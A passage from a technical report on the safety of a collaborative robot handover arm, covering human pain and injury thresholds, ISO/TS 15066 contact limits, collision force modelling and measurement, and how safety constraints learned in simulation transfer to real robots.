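Both temple figures are uncertain because only 20 people took the test. The 95% confidence interval for the 90 N limit runs from 62 to 139 N. The 22 N figure depends even more on the shape of the fitted curve, since only one person in a group of 20 would be expected to fall below it.

Sex also affects the pain threshold at many places on the body. The full model shifts the curve according to the share of men in the group, and the proposed limits assume a group that is 70% men. For a blunt impact on the deltoid, the 75th percentile of the pain threshold, calculated from the fitted parameters, is about 85 N for women and 143 N for men. At the proposed limit of 110 N, roughly nine in ten women and about half of men would feel pain.

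Contact below the biomechanical limits can still hurt, so a designer who writes these limits into a cost function is choosing how many people may be hurt slightly, and which people. The choice is defensible if contact is rare and the pain is brief, but the designer should state it in the safety argument.

### Large disagreements between studies

The existing impact limits are much higher than those Behrens and colleagues propose. Han and colleagues compare them with results from their own 2024 trial, in which a pendulum of about 13 kg struck 37 young men on the deltoid and the thigh. All the measured values are 75th percentiles.

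| Source | Contact | Deltoid | Thigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/TS 15066 | Impact limit | 300 N | 440 N |
| Han and colleagues | Metal cylinder, 40 mm radius, limb free | 272 N | 311 N |
| Han and colleagues | Metal wedge, 5 mm edge radius, limb free | 168 N | 255 N |
| Behrens and colleagues | Foam disc, 30 mm across, limb strapped down | 115 N | 204 N |

Some of the spread comes from the test conditions. In Magdeburg the limb could not move away, and the contact area was small. The participants' sex also contributes, because the other trial had no women. But Han and colleagues tested the same men with the cylinder and the wedge, and changing the shape alone lowered the deltoid value by more than a third. They conclude that a single force limit for each body part may not be enough for robots of different shapes.

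The standard's limit is above all three measured values at both places. For the deltoid, it looks more like an injury limit than a pain limit. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that blunt injuries begin at about three times the force at which pain begins. That would put the onset of injury at the deltoid near 345 N, not far above the permitted 300 N. This rough calculation suggests that a robot could comply with the current limit and still cause pain to nearly everyone it struck on the deltoid.

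The Mainz pressures, the part of the list with the best experimental basis, are also in doubt. Behrens and colleagues repeated the clamping test on 11 people with the same kind of probe. The Mainz values were 2.8 times theirs on average, and almost seven times theirs at the abdomen (335 N/cm² against 49). The Mainz abdominal pressure is hard to explain physically because soft tissue spreads a load. Over even one square centimetre, 335 N/cm² would need a force of about 335 N, but the Mainz team reported 36 N. Behrens and colleagues also suspect that values published as the 80th percentile were the 90th.

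A Korean study supports the lower figures. In *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, Park, Han and colleagues (2019) clamped 90 men at 15 places with a probe of the same size. Their 90th percentiles were on average only 20% above the matching Magdeburg values, even though they set the threshold at a higher level of pain. They told volunteers to stop at 4 to 5 on a ten-point scale, described as half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door, while the Magdeburg volunteers were told to stop at slight pain.

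The Magdeburg pressures are not definitive. The sensor film did not cover the corners of the probe, so the researchers had to estimate the pressure there, and they ran out of money for the simulation that would have checked the estimates. Their proposed clamping pressures are also based on the same 11 people. Still, two independent groups found values below the standard's pressure limits at most of the places they tested, so those limits may be too high, especially for soft parts of the body.

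### From pain to bruises

Standards committees based contact limits on pain rather than injury partly because pain was easier to measure. According to Park and colleagues, accurate data on mild injuries did not exist, and experiments to collect them raised ethical problems. They add that pain begins at a lower load than injury, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should cause no injury.

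Pain studies offer some indirect support. None of the Magdeburg volunteers was injured, even slightly. Park and colleagues had a dermatologist examine 4,050 photographs taken straight after clamping. Dents in the skin appeared in 44% of them and redness in 31%, but there were only four scratches, and no damage lasted until the next day. However, these volunteers stopped at their own pain threshold, whereas a limit at the 75th percentile allows contact above most people's threshold.

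Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2023), in *A statistical model to predict the occurrence of blunt impact injuries*, tested whether existing pain limits also protect people from injury. They struck 22 people at four places on the hand and arm with a pendulum, slowly raising the intensity over several weeks until a bruise or swelling appeared. They then calculated the load at which a quarter of people would be injured and compared it with the pain limits. The limits gave suitable protection, but not at every location.

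This is the best available evidence that pain limits prevent injury, but it covers only four of 29 places on the body, and a failure at even one of them is a reason for caution about the other 25. The comparison also used the 25th percentile of injury, so a pain limit just below that value could still bruise nearly a quarter of the people struck. The hand and forearm are at least the parts that the handover arm is most likely to hit.

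### Edges and tools

All the human data above concern blunt or semi-sharp surfaces. Behrens and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 does not allow sharp shapes on the surface of a collaborative robot, and Zimmermann's slides advise designers to avoid pointed or sharp contours. But a robot arm that hands over parts may be holding something sharp or pointed, such as a metal bracket or a screwdriver.

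Testing sharp objects on volunteers would be unethical, so Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) used pigs' feet in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*. The small rear claws stood in for fingers and the back of the foot for the back of the hand. The researchers tied the specimens to one pendulum, which represented the person's arm, and struck them with another, which represented the robot. They used a 90-degree wedge, an unfinished edge and a sheet 1.6 mm thick, all in hard aluminium, at speeds of 1 to 2 metres per second. In these 1,080 tests, the impactor struck at 45 or 70 degrees and dragged along the skin, whereas earlier experiments had used perpendicular blows.

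The tests produced 107 skin cuts, 50 abrasions and 7 tendon injuries. These injuries occurred in 11% of the impacts at 45 degrees and 19% of those at 70 degrees. Kirschner and colleagues found that, in the more severe arm condition, the skin stayed intact below 2.68 joules for the wedge, 1.10 for the sheet and 0.78 for the edge. Comparison with the earlier data showed that shearing contact allowed more than twice as much energy before injury as perpendicular blows. A designer who wants a cautious limit for a free hand should therefore use the perpendicular values.

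The handover arm reaches the 0.78-joule threshold at about 0.23 metres per second if all of its 30 kg takes part in the collision. How much of the mass takes part depends on the physics of the impact. Even that threshold may be too high. It is close to the lowest energy tested with the edge, about 0.7 joules, and Kirschner and colleagues call for more experiments at lower energies. They also expect human skin to be no tougher than pigskin. Their thresholds are 5th percentiles, so some injuries can occur below them, and they apply only to contact surfaces similar to the ones tested.

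### People and contacts outside the data

The neck is the clearest gap in the data. The physicians who advised the Magdeburg team ruled out all tests on the neck muscle because nerves that control vital functions run close to it, and a blow there could make a volunteer lose consciousness and fall. Other researchers, including Park and colleagues, have clamped the neck muscle, but the proposed impact limit of 110 N is an estimate. Behrens and colleagues multiplied the temple value by 1.2, the ratio between the two places in the Mainz clamping data. The estimate may well predict when a blow to the neck starts to hurt, but it doesn't address the danger that led the physicians to forbid the tests, since a nerve could be affected at a force that causes little pain.

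The head raises a similar problem. The list gives values for the forehead, the temple and the jaw muscle, but none for the eyes, nose or teeth. Behrens and colleagues warn that pain thresholds vary a good deal even within small areas, so their limits hold only for the exact places they tested. *Safety of machinery*, an ISO draft that covers machines in general, avoids the problem by applying its limits only to the body up to and including the shoulders.

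No study here included children. The Magdeburg volunteers were of working age, which in Germany means 16 to 67, and physicians had excluded anyone with a relevant health condition. The Korean volunteers were all men aged 50 or younger. These samples fit the purpose of ISO 10218-2, which excludes consumer and service robots, along with hazards that arise when the public or non-working adults have access (ISO, 2025). A company cannot use these limits as evidence that the handover arm is safe in a kitchen or a care home.

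Pain may also be a less reliable warning of injury for older people. Park and colleagues found that men over 30 tolerated more pressure before feeling pain than men under 30, by up to about a third depending on the part of the body. If that trend continues while skin and bones become more fragile, the margin between pain and injury shrinks with age. Nobody has measured whether this happens. Behrens and colleagues, citing earlier research, think age affects pain thresholds less than sex does.

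Repeated contact is the most important gap for a learned policy. Behrens and colleagues designed their limits for contact caused by human error or technical failure, which should be rare. They struck the same place about every five seconds, and cite other studies that found no clear evidence that this changes the pain threshold. That reassures them about their measurements, but a test session is very different from a year of work. If a policy learned to nudge a worker's hand at 80% of the limit in each of a thousand handovers a day, it would comply every time, but no experiment described here shows how the hand would be affected after a month. The draft *Safety of machinery* at least sorts contacts by frequency as well as type, and has a separate group for sliding contact.

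### Is pain too strict a criterion?

Many researchers who measure pain thresholds think that limits based on them may be too cautious. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, argue that such limits can reduce productivity because a robot has to move slowly to meet them. To support less restrictive limits, they clamped 40 young men at 29 places and recorded the onset of pain and the most pain each volunteer could bear. Behrens and colleagues also expect pain limits to lead to slow robots. Given the roughly threefold gap between pain and injury, they called in 2022 for a discussion about allowing slightly more severe contact, such as the onset of injury, in future standards. KAN had already recommended ways to categorise minor injuries in 2014.

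Pain is also hard to regulate because it depends on mood, attention and expectation as well as force, whereas anyone can see a bruise. And industry accepts small injuries from other tools, such as hammers, so it may seem odd to hold robots to a higher standard.

The limits in use are less strict than the phrase "pain onset" suggests. At the 75th percentile most people already feel pain, and some of the standard's impact forces are more than twice the measured pain limits. Raising the limits further would use up a margin that also has to cover people who bruise easily, contact a few centimetres from the tested spot, and grippers with a narrower edge than the test probe. Workers may also object to being hurt regularly, even if it leaves no mark. Zanella and colleagues treat it as an open question whether safety means only preventing injury or also avoiding pain and discomfort.

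The case for relaxing the limits is strongest for rare, blunt contact with the hand or arm, where researchers have measured the onset of injury. It is much weaker for contact that happens as a normal part of the task. Extending an injury-based limit to the thigh or ribs would require further trials with volunteers willing to be bruised there, and an ethics committee seems very unlikely to approve such a trial for the temple.

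## Predicting and measuring the force of a robot collision

To use the contact limits, a designer has to know how hard the robot will hit at a given speed. ISO/TS 15066 provides a formula based on a simple model with two masses and a spring. Engineers can also drive the robot into an instrument and measure the force. The calculated and measured forces often differ widely, and measurement becomes much harder when a learned policy controls the arm.

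### Two masses and a spring

Zanella and colleagues derive the formula from basic mechanics. They model the robot as a single mass m_R moving at speed v towards a body part of mass m_H at rest, and the soft tissue between them as a spring of stiffness k.

1. As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up until both move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum makes this speed m_R v / (m_R + m_H).
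2. The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before. The difference is ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) is called the reduced mass.
3. The spring holds the missing energy. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F² / 2k.
4. Setting the two amounts equal gives the peak force:

> F = v √(μk)

For a given force limit, the highest permitted speed is therefore F_max / √(μk).

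The robot's mass in this formula is its effective mass, or how heavy the arm feels at the point of contact. ISO/TS 15066 sets it at the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts. The handover arm has 30 kg of moving mass, so its effective mass is 15 kg with an empty gripper.

For a hand, the specification gives a mass of 0.6 kg, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and an impact limit of 280 N. The reduced mass is 0.6 × 15 / 15.6 = 0.577 kg, and √(0.577 × 75,000) is 208. The arm therefore hits the hand with 208 N for every metre per second of speed, and the force reaches the limit at about 1.35 m/s.

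The same calculation gives very different speeds for other body parts. The values below come from the specification's body model, as reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). The clamping limits are doubled for impact.

| Body part | Mass (kg) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Impact limit (N) | Highest speed of the handover arm (m/s) |
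|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.6 | 75 | 280 | 1.35 |
| Upper arm | 3 | 30 | 300 | 1.10 |
| Back | 40 | 35 | 420 | 0.68 |
| Chest | 40 | 25 | 280 | 0.54 |
| Lower leg | 75 | 60 | 260 | 0.30 |

The back has softer tissue and a higher force limit than the hand, but the robot may move only half as fast when it could hit the back. This is because a light hand moves away when the robot arm hits it, while a 40 kg torso mostly stays where it is and absorbs more of the energy.

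These are relative speeds, so if the worker reaches for the part at 1 m/s, the arm may approach the hand at only 0.35 m/s. The permitted speed is also proportional to the force limit, so any uncertainty about the limit makes the speed equally uncertain. With the 110 N limit that Behrens and colleagues proposed for the upper arm, the permitted speed falls from 1.10 to 0.40 m/s.

### When the hand cannot move away

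A hand lying flat on the bench cannot move away from the robot, so engineers usually model it as a body of infinite mass. The reduced mass is then the robot's full 15 kg, and the 280 N limit allows only 0.26 m/s. If the arm keeps pressing for more than half a second, the clamping limit of 140 N applies and the formula gives 0.13 m/s, a tenth of the speed for a free hand.

Many collaborative robots detect a collision and back off at once, so contact with a trapped hand may be very short. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) point out in *ISO/TS 15066* that the specification has no consistent category for such contact, which fits properly under neither clamping nor impact. One of its definitions separates the two by whether the body part can recoil, while another also considers how long the contact lasts.

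An assessor could defend several readings. For the UR10e arm from Universal Robots, treating the contact as an ordinary impact on a 0.6 kg hand allows more than four times the speed allowed by assuming an infinite mass. Under other readings, the assessor relies on measurement instead of the formula, and either the clamping limit or the impact limit applies, depending on the reading.

To see which reading was realistic, Kirschner and colleagues drove four collaborative robots into an instrument that imitates a trapped hand. They did not test the first reading because they expected it to produce more than 500 N, the most the instrument could take. With an infinite hand mass, they chose speeds that should have kept the force within 280 N. The measured forces ranged from 228 to 427 N, and the highest came from a Techman TM5 moving at just 0.28 m/s. For a Franka Emika robot, they also calculated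 the effective mass from a detailed model of the arm, which made the prediction less safe. The calculated mass was 2.9 kg instead of 5.54 kg, which permitted a higher speed, and at that speed the arm hit with up to 413 N.

They also report that the formula overestimates forces on the back by more than 100 N in most cases, but there is reason to doubt this from their own measurements. For the readings with an infinite body mass, they list the same test speeds for the back as for the hand. At those speeds, the formula predicts about 175 N for each robot if the robot's mass comes from the standard rule. Seven of the eight measured forces were higher, up to 311 N.

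### Force maps

The force also depends on where in its workspace the robot hits something. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured 934 impacts of a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa moving down onto a fixed instrument. At the same speed, the force could more than double from one place to another. It was generally greatest at low heights close to the robot's base.

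The UR10e has about the same moving mass as the handover arm, so the formula again allows 0.26 m/s for a brief impact on a trapped hand. At that speed, the equation that Svarny and colleagues fitted to their measurements gives about 480 N at a point 0.52 metres from the base and 0.14 metres up, and about 180 N at a point 0.89 metres from the base and 0.46 metres up. The formula predicts roughly 280 N at both points, which is dangerously low for the first and needlessly cautious for the second.

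Part of the reason is that an arm's effective mass changes with its posture. A push across an outstretched arm swings it easily, while a push along its length has to move almost all of it. Robotics researchers calculate the effective mass in a direction u as

> m = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

where M describes how hard the joints are to accelerate and J converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. Both change with the joint angles.

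Even this version leaves out the motors, which may keep pushing during the impact or pull the arm back. In the 2020 experiments, the UR10e bounced off the instrument, while the KUKA stayed in contact and oscillated. Svarny and colleagues therefore argue that, in the same situation, the higher impact limit could apply to the UR10e and the clamping limit to the KUKA.

### Soft covers and newer measurements

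*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) adds padding to the comparison. It reports 2,250 collisions with the same two types of arm and a conventional industrial robot weighing about 255 kg. The padding is an air-filled skin with pressure sensors that can trigger a stop. When the instrument could recoil, the skin cut the peak force by 40 to 46%, whether or not its sensors were active. In these tests, even the unpadded industrial robot's collision forces stayed below 280 N at speeds up to 0.6 m/s.

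When the instrument could not recoil, the result depended mainly on how the robot stopped. With the UR10e in its least restrictive safety setting, a skin that triggered the ordinary protective stop lowered the force by 10% on average. The same skin connected to the emergency stop lowered it by 56%. Svarny and colleagues also inferred the mass that would have caused the measured push. In some slow collisions it was 60 kg, though the UR10e's calculated effective mass was 12.5 kg. They suspect that the controller's behaviour explains much of the gap.

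They extend the formula by subtracting the energy that the padding absorbs, ½k_s d_s², where k_s is the pad's stiffness and d_s is the distance it can compress. The permitted speed for a UR10e clamping a hand then rises from 0.13 to 0.26 m/s. The extended formula's predictions were closer to the measurements, but it assumes that the pad compresses fully, so it cannot be used for slow impacts.

Two publications from 2026 found that the formula overestimated the force of a collision. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2026) wanted a UR10e to keep working after harmless contacts instead of stopping at every touch. They measured 60 impacts at 0.4 m/s on a fixed instrument. The forces averaged 98 N, or about 117 N after correcting for the foam they had to put on the instrument. The formula predicted 175 N with a posture-dependent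 mass and 210 N with a simpler estimate of the mass.

Rustler and colleagues call the predictions conservative, and on average they were, but the corrected forces had a standard deviation of 53 N. If the forces were normally distributed, about a third of the impacts would have exceeded the 140 N clamping limit, and one in seven would have exceeded the predicted 175 N. Some of this spread came from the test, because the reading depended on how squarely the arm hit the instrument and when it received the stop command. The researchers accept that their work shows feasibility and is not a complete safety validation.

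A paper on modeling human–robot impact dynamics covers a KUKA LBR iiwa 14 in four postures and uses an instrument adjusted to imitate five body regions.

*Modeling Human–Robot Impact Dynamics in Collaborative Applications* (2026) reports that the formula with the standard effective mass significantly overestimated peak forces. Kirschner and colleagues, however, had measured up to 368 N with the same type of arm where the formula allowed for 280 N. The two experiments used different body regions and test positions, so both results may be correct.

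The 2026 experiments also produced a statistical model that predicts the peak force from the contact speed and three joint angles, with a typical error of 23 N. A robot could run such a model while it works. But the training and test data came from the same four postures, so the error in a new posture could be much larger.

### How ISO/PAS 5672 organises a test

Because predictions are so unreliable, assessors need measurements. Fraunhofer IFF's *New ISO Standard for Testing the Forces of Cobot Collisions* quotes Roland Behrens, who led the group that drafted a common test method, as saying that national rules for these tests used to leave many points open and partly contradicted each other. ISO (2023) published the resulting method as ISO/PAS 5672, which specifies how to measure both force and pressure.

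The instrument stands in for the body part and typically has a spring of matching stiffness, a force sensor and a soft layer that imitates flesh. The device in *Modeling Human–Robot Impact Dynamics in Collaborative Applications* is built to this specification and uses 7 mm of firm polyurethane for the hardest body regions and 21 mm of soft silicone for the softest. Measuring pressure requires a separate sensor because a force reading does not show how the load is spread.

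For a crushing hazard, the tester places the instrument where the body part would be trapped. For an impact, there are two options. The measuring unit can be movable, so that it recoils as a free body part would, or the tester can use a fixed instrument and convert the reading. In the two-mass model, the conversion is

> force on a free body part = measured force × √(m_H / (m_H + m_R))

For a hand and the 15 kg handover arm, the factor is 0.196, so a reading of 400 N corresponds to about 78 N on a free hand. But the conversion depends on the arm's effective mass, the uncertain quantity that a measurement was supposed to avoid. If the effective mass in that posture is really 5 kg, the converted force is 40% too low. The force can also exceed the instrument's range. At 1.35 m/s, the model predicts over 1,400 N on a fixed instrument, while the one that Svarny and Rustler used measures up to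 500 N.

The specification then covers preparation, test runs, analysis and the report, with worked examples for a pick-and-place robot and a mobile picker. ISO (2023) excludes friction and shearing from its scope. It also excludes methods for identifying contact hazards, so the assessor has to use the risk assessment to decide where to measure.

Measuring collision force is manageable when the robot runs a fixed programme. An engineer can watch the arm's path and put the instrument where the arm comes close to the bench or the worker. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours, including set-up, to find a compliant speed for one position and one body part. Three positions and two body parts would take 5.2 hours. They note that the work must be repeated whenever the robot cell changes.

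### Validating an arm without a fixed programme

The handover policy adjusts the arm's motion to the worker's hands. If someone reaches in from an unusual angle, the arm may take a posture that never occurred during testing, move faster than before, or press a hand against a fixture it normally avoids. Retraining the policy could change all of this again.

Measuring every posture is impractical. The UR10e has six joints, but Svarny and colleagues confirmed that turning the base hardly affects the force, which leaves five joints to vary. Five settings for each would give 3,125 postures. At 0.87 hours per posture, the tests would take about 2,700 hours for a single body part and direction of impact. Force maps need far fewer measurements, but Svarny and colleagues do not expect theirs to hold for other impact directions or arm postures, even on the same robot.

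One response is to search for the worst contact. An optimiser varies whatever the policy reacts to, such as the position of the worker's hand and the moment it moves. It simulates the policy each time and keeps the cases with the highest predicted force. Engineers then reproduce those cases on the real arm, with an instrument in place of the hand. This tests the policy's actual behaviour and doesn't slow the robot down. But a search can miss a dangerous case, and it depends on accurate force predictions. With the standard formula, it would rank the two UR10e positions above as equally bad, although the force at one is more than two and a half times the force at the other.

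A designer can instead limit speed and force everywhere, whatever the policy commands. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023) do this with an energy allowance in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*. Speeding up the arm uses some of the allowance, and when little is left, the controller scales down the command. This keeps the arm's kinetic energy below the chosen limit, and the controller does not need an accurate model of the robot. They have shown this only in simulation. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses barrier functions for a similar purpose.

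Such bounds slow the robot down. The impact limit for a hand corresponds to 0.52 joules, which restricts an effective mass of 15 kg to 0.26 m/s, even if the hand is free. At the clamping speed of 0.13 m/s, the handover arm would need nearly eight seconds of its ten-second episode to carry a part one metre. Sustained pressure requires a separate force limit, because an arm that presses on a trapped hand without moving has no kinetic energy. A uniform speed limit also has to be low enough for the worst posture, which somebody still has to find and measure.

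Restricting the workspace removes some dangerous situations. If the arm has to stay well clear of the bench, the posts and other hard surfaces, it has fewer ways to trap a hand and can use the higher speeds allowed for free body parts. Rustler and colleagues suggest that, without a cage around the robot, contacts can generally count as free impacts unless the arm is moving towards the surface it stands on. This is less certain at a busy workbench, where a worker may be leaning against a rack. The arm can also trap fingers between its own links. Still, engineers can properly map a smaller workspace with fewer permitted postures.

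For the handover arm, the sensible order is to restrict the workspace first, then set speed and force limits from measurements inside it, and use the search to look for contacts the engineers overlooked. The restrictions and limits count as protection only if certified safety functions enforce them. They also give the policy less freedom to find fast or unusual ways of handing over a part, which may remove some of the reason for using a learned policy.

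### When simulated forces count as evidence

Searching for the worst contact and computing a training cost from the contact limits both require simulated forces. The first requirement is a fine enough time scale. In the two-mass model, the force on a free hand peaks about 4 milliseconds after contact begins, and contact ends after about 9 milliseconds. The policy acts only every 20 milliseconds, so a simulator that records the force once per decision may miss the peak or the whole collision.

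A simulator also has to reproduce how long the contact lasts. Many physics engines treat colliding bodies as almost rigid and calculate the change in momentum that keeps them apart, but the same change in momentum can produce very different forces depending on the duration of the contact. When Rustler and colleagues estimated the force on a hanging bucket from how far it swung, an impact at 0.6 m/s came to 198 N for a 20 ms contact and 79 N for a 50 ms contact. To get the duration right, a simulator needs realistic stiffness and damping for the body part and any padding on the robot. To predict pressure, it also needs the shape of the contact area.

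The model must then reproduce the robot's reaction, including how quickly the robot detects a collision, which kind of stop it triggers and whether it backs away. The soft-skin experiments show that the choice of stop alone can change the force by half. Manufacturers keep much of this behaviour inside proprietary controllers, so a developer may have to infer it from measurements. The model must also establish whether the simulated person's hand is free or trapped.

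To prove a simulator's force predictions, someone would have to compare them with real impacts in postures, directions and speeds that nobody used to adjust the simulator. The largest underestimate matters more here than the average error. Svarny and colleagues report that their force maps underestimated force by at most 3.6% on the UR10e and 9.3% on the KUKA, and they suggest adding 10% to every prediction. They tested only within the region they had mapped. A simulator for a learned policy would need similarly small underestimates across every posture the policy is allowed to reach.

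Repeated contact is even harder to predict. Rustler and colleagues tried to match their simulated buckets to the real ones, but a robot that stopped at every touch did so about eight times per task in reality and 4.5 times in simulation, probably because the real buckets swung back differently. A simulator with errors like these can still help engineers choose which contacts to measure if it ranks them roughly correctly.

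## Whether a constraint met in simulation holds on the real robot

In simulation, the handover policy's cost depends on the arm's motion, its sensor readings and the worker's behaviour, as well as on collision force. The simulator can get any of these wrong, so a policy that stays within its budget in training can exceed it at the real bench.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish this mismatch, the sim-to-real gap, from the performance gap, which is the difference between one policy's results in simulation and on the real robot. They define the performance gap for reward, but the same subtraction works for cost:

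> safety gap = C_real(π) − C_sim(π)

Only a positive gap is dangerous, and its size depends on the policy as well as the simulator. A crude model may be enough for a policy that moves slowly and keeps its distance, but a policy that stops the gripper two centimetres from the worker's hand needs an accurate model of the brakes.

### Where simulation and reality differ

The survey by Aljalbout and colleagues lists many sources of the gap, and most of them apply to the handover arm.

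- Dynamics: most simulators treat a robot's links as perfectly rigid and its joints as ideal. Real links bend and vibrate under load, and real gears have some play.
- Contact: to run quickly, simulators often reduce a contact area to a few points and simplify the friction. A part that sits firmly in the simulated gripper may slip out of the real one.
- Sensing: simulated noise is usually random scatter of a fixed size. Real depth cameras lose data in patterns, especially at the edges of objects.
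- Delay: motors, filters and networks all add lag. If the estimate of the hand's position is 60 milliseconds old and the hand is moving at 1 m/s, the estimate is 6 cm out.
- Wear: friction, stiffness and play in the joints change over months of use, and motors behave differently as they warm up.
- People: simulated humans typically follow preset movements with a few basic reactions to the robot.

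A small modelling error can cause a large change in a robot's learned behaviour, because training reinforces whatever earns more reward. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) warns that unrestricted training in simulation can exploit errors in contact and dynamics, producing unsafe behaviour that doesn't transfer. *Into My Arms* (2026) gives an example from a robot that moves people from a bed to a wheelchair. The developers had fixed the wheelchair in place in the simulator, so some policies pushed hard against it to help place the person. A real wheelchair would have tipped over. After the developers enlarged the simulated chair's collision shape, the real robot stayed clear of the chair.

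In the same project, the simulated and real robots produced very different joint torques over the same bed-to-chair movement. The simulator calculated torque with an ideal formula, while the real robot used an impedance controller whose equations the developers did not know. Keeping the simulated torque within a limit would therefore have revealed little about the real torque.

Human behaviour is the hardest part to check. *HRIBench* (2026) presents a simulated benchmark for collaboration between people and robots, and uses a dedicated model to generate human motion. It still cautions that the simulated people cannot capture the full variability of real ones, and advises against treating the benchmark as a real-world safety evaluation.

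### Training across many simulators

The most common remedy is domain randomisation. The developer trains the policy in many variants of the simulator, each with random values for quantities such as mass, friction, delay and sensor noise, rather than in one simulator with a best guess for each. The policy has to learn behaviour that works across the whole range, which the developer hopes includes the real robot. Aljalbout and colleagues credit the method with some of the most impressive results in robotics, including four-legged walking and champion-level drone racing.

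With ξ for one set of random values, the constrained problem becomes

> maximise the average of R(π, ξ) over ξ
>
> subject to the average of C(π, ξ) over ξ ≤ d

The constraint applies to the average over all the variants, but the company installs one arm at one bench. Suppose the handover policy has a cost of 0 in nine of ten variants and 8 in the tenth, which has the longest sensor delay. The average is 0.8, within a budget of 1. If the real sensors are as slow as those in the tenth variant, the real cost is 8.

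*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a problem other than averaging with an example in which every simulator is close to reality but the trained policy is still unsafe. A robot chooses once between a risky and a cautious action, and either may lead to a state that brings both reward and cost at every later step. The following numbers are one case of the paper's general construction. The discount factor is 0.9, so the later costs, once discounted, add up to 9.

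| | Risky action | Cautious action |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of reaching the costly state, every simulator | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Probability of reaching the costly state, reality | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Simulated cost | 4.95 | 4.50 |
| Real cost | 5.40 | 4.95 |

With a budget of 4.95, training selects the risky action because it earns more reward and just meets the constraint in simulation. On the real robot, the risky action breaks the constraint, and only the cautious action would have been safe. Comparing the simulators would not have revealed the error, because they are all identical in this example.

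Training on a wider range of variants does not always help either. When As and colleagues trained policies for a simulated race car, they widened the range of its throttle parameter in steps from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. The policies broke the constraint at every range when tested in a more realistic simulator.

Another approach is to give more weight during training to the possible models of the robot that lead to higher cost or lower reward under the current policy. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) does this with a method called RAMU, and proves that it is equivalent to protecting against the worst distribution over models within a certain set. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) compares RAMU with a stricter method that protects against the worst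 individual model. The stricter method met the constraint in 87% of the simulated test environments, compared with 80% for RAMU, with slightly less reward.

### SPiDR's bound on the real cost

SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", keeps the average but adds a charge for uncertainty. As and colleagues start from a bound on how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one:

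> C_real(π) ≤ average of C(π, ξ) + (γL / (1 − γ)) × average of D

D is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of the simulated and real next states, roughly how far one would have to shift to match the other. The average is over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulators. L is the maximum rate at which the expected future cost can change with the state, and γ is the discount factor.

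The second term grows quickly. With γ = 0.99, the fraction γ / (1 − γ) is 99. If moving the handover arm one centimetre closer to the worker can raise the expected future cost by up to 0.1, L is 10 per metre. A prediction error of one millimetre at each step in the simulator then makes the second term 99 × 10 × 0.001, or about 1. To guarantee a real cost of at most 1, the simulated cost would have to be almost zero.

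The algorithm turns this bound into a training signal:

1. Draw many sets of physical parameters at random and start a simulated episode with each.
2. At each step, let the policy choose an action and compute the next state in that episode's simulator.
3. Give the same state and action to n other simulators with different parameters, and record the next state that each one predicts.
4. Calculate the variance of these predictions for every component of the state, and add the variances up. The sum is v.
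5. Charge the policy c + λv instead of the ordinary cost c, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
6. Train on the penalised cost with any algorithm for constrained problems, keeping the original budget d.

The policy learns to avoid situations where a small change in the physics greatly changes the outcome. For the handover arm, v would probably be low when the arm moves a light part slowly and high when it swings a heavy part while fully extended. In three simulated walking and running tasks, As and colleagues found that eight extra simulators were enough to keep the cost within the budget, and that using up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

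### A race car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues evaluated SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. They trained policies entirely in simulation with five random seeds, then tested each policy five times on the real car or ten times on the Go1.

The car had to reach a goal past three circular obstacles. Its cost was its kinetic energy at each time step inside an obstacle, plus 1 for each time step outside the arena. The Go1 followed commands to walk and turn, and its cost was 1 for each time step in which any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range. Too much joint motion can make the legs hit each other, which may cause a fall or damage the robot. The appendices define these costs exactly but do not tabulate the budgets for the hardware tests.

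Ordinary domain randomisation met the constraint in simulation but violated it by a wide margin on both real robots. SPiDR met the constraint on both. On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward, because the other policies drove faster and often overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost about the same amount of performance between simulation and reality. The pattern was the same when As and colleagues repeated the Go1 test with PPO as the underlying learning algorithm.

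They also tried the simpler remedy of training the car with a smaller budget and keeping the difference as a safety margin. Simulated budgets of 7.5 and 0 both reduced the real cost, but not enough. With a budget of 0, training never found a policy that met the constraint. This suggests that where the extra caution is applied matters as well as how much is applied.

The comparison with RAMU is less informative because RAMU trained in a single simulator with default settings, without domain randomisation. On the real Go1, its policies followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's completed every trial. As and colleagues think the lack of domain randomisation is the main reason RAMU failed, and that adding it might improve transfer. RAMU and SPiDR performed about equally well in most of the simulated benchmarks.

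The hardware results are good evidence that a constraint met in simulation can be violated on a real robot, and that penalising uncertainty can help. Five or ten trials can reveal violations as frequent as those under ordinary domain randomisation, but not rare ones. Neither of the two costs involves contact between a robot and a person.

### When every simulator has the same error

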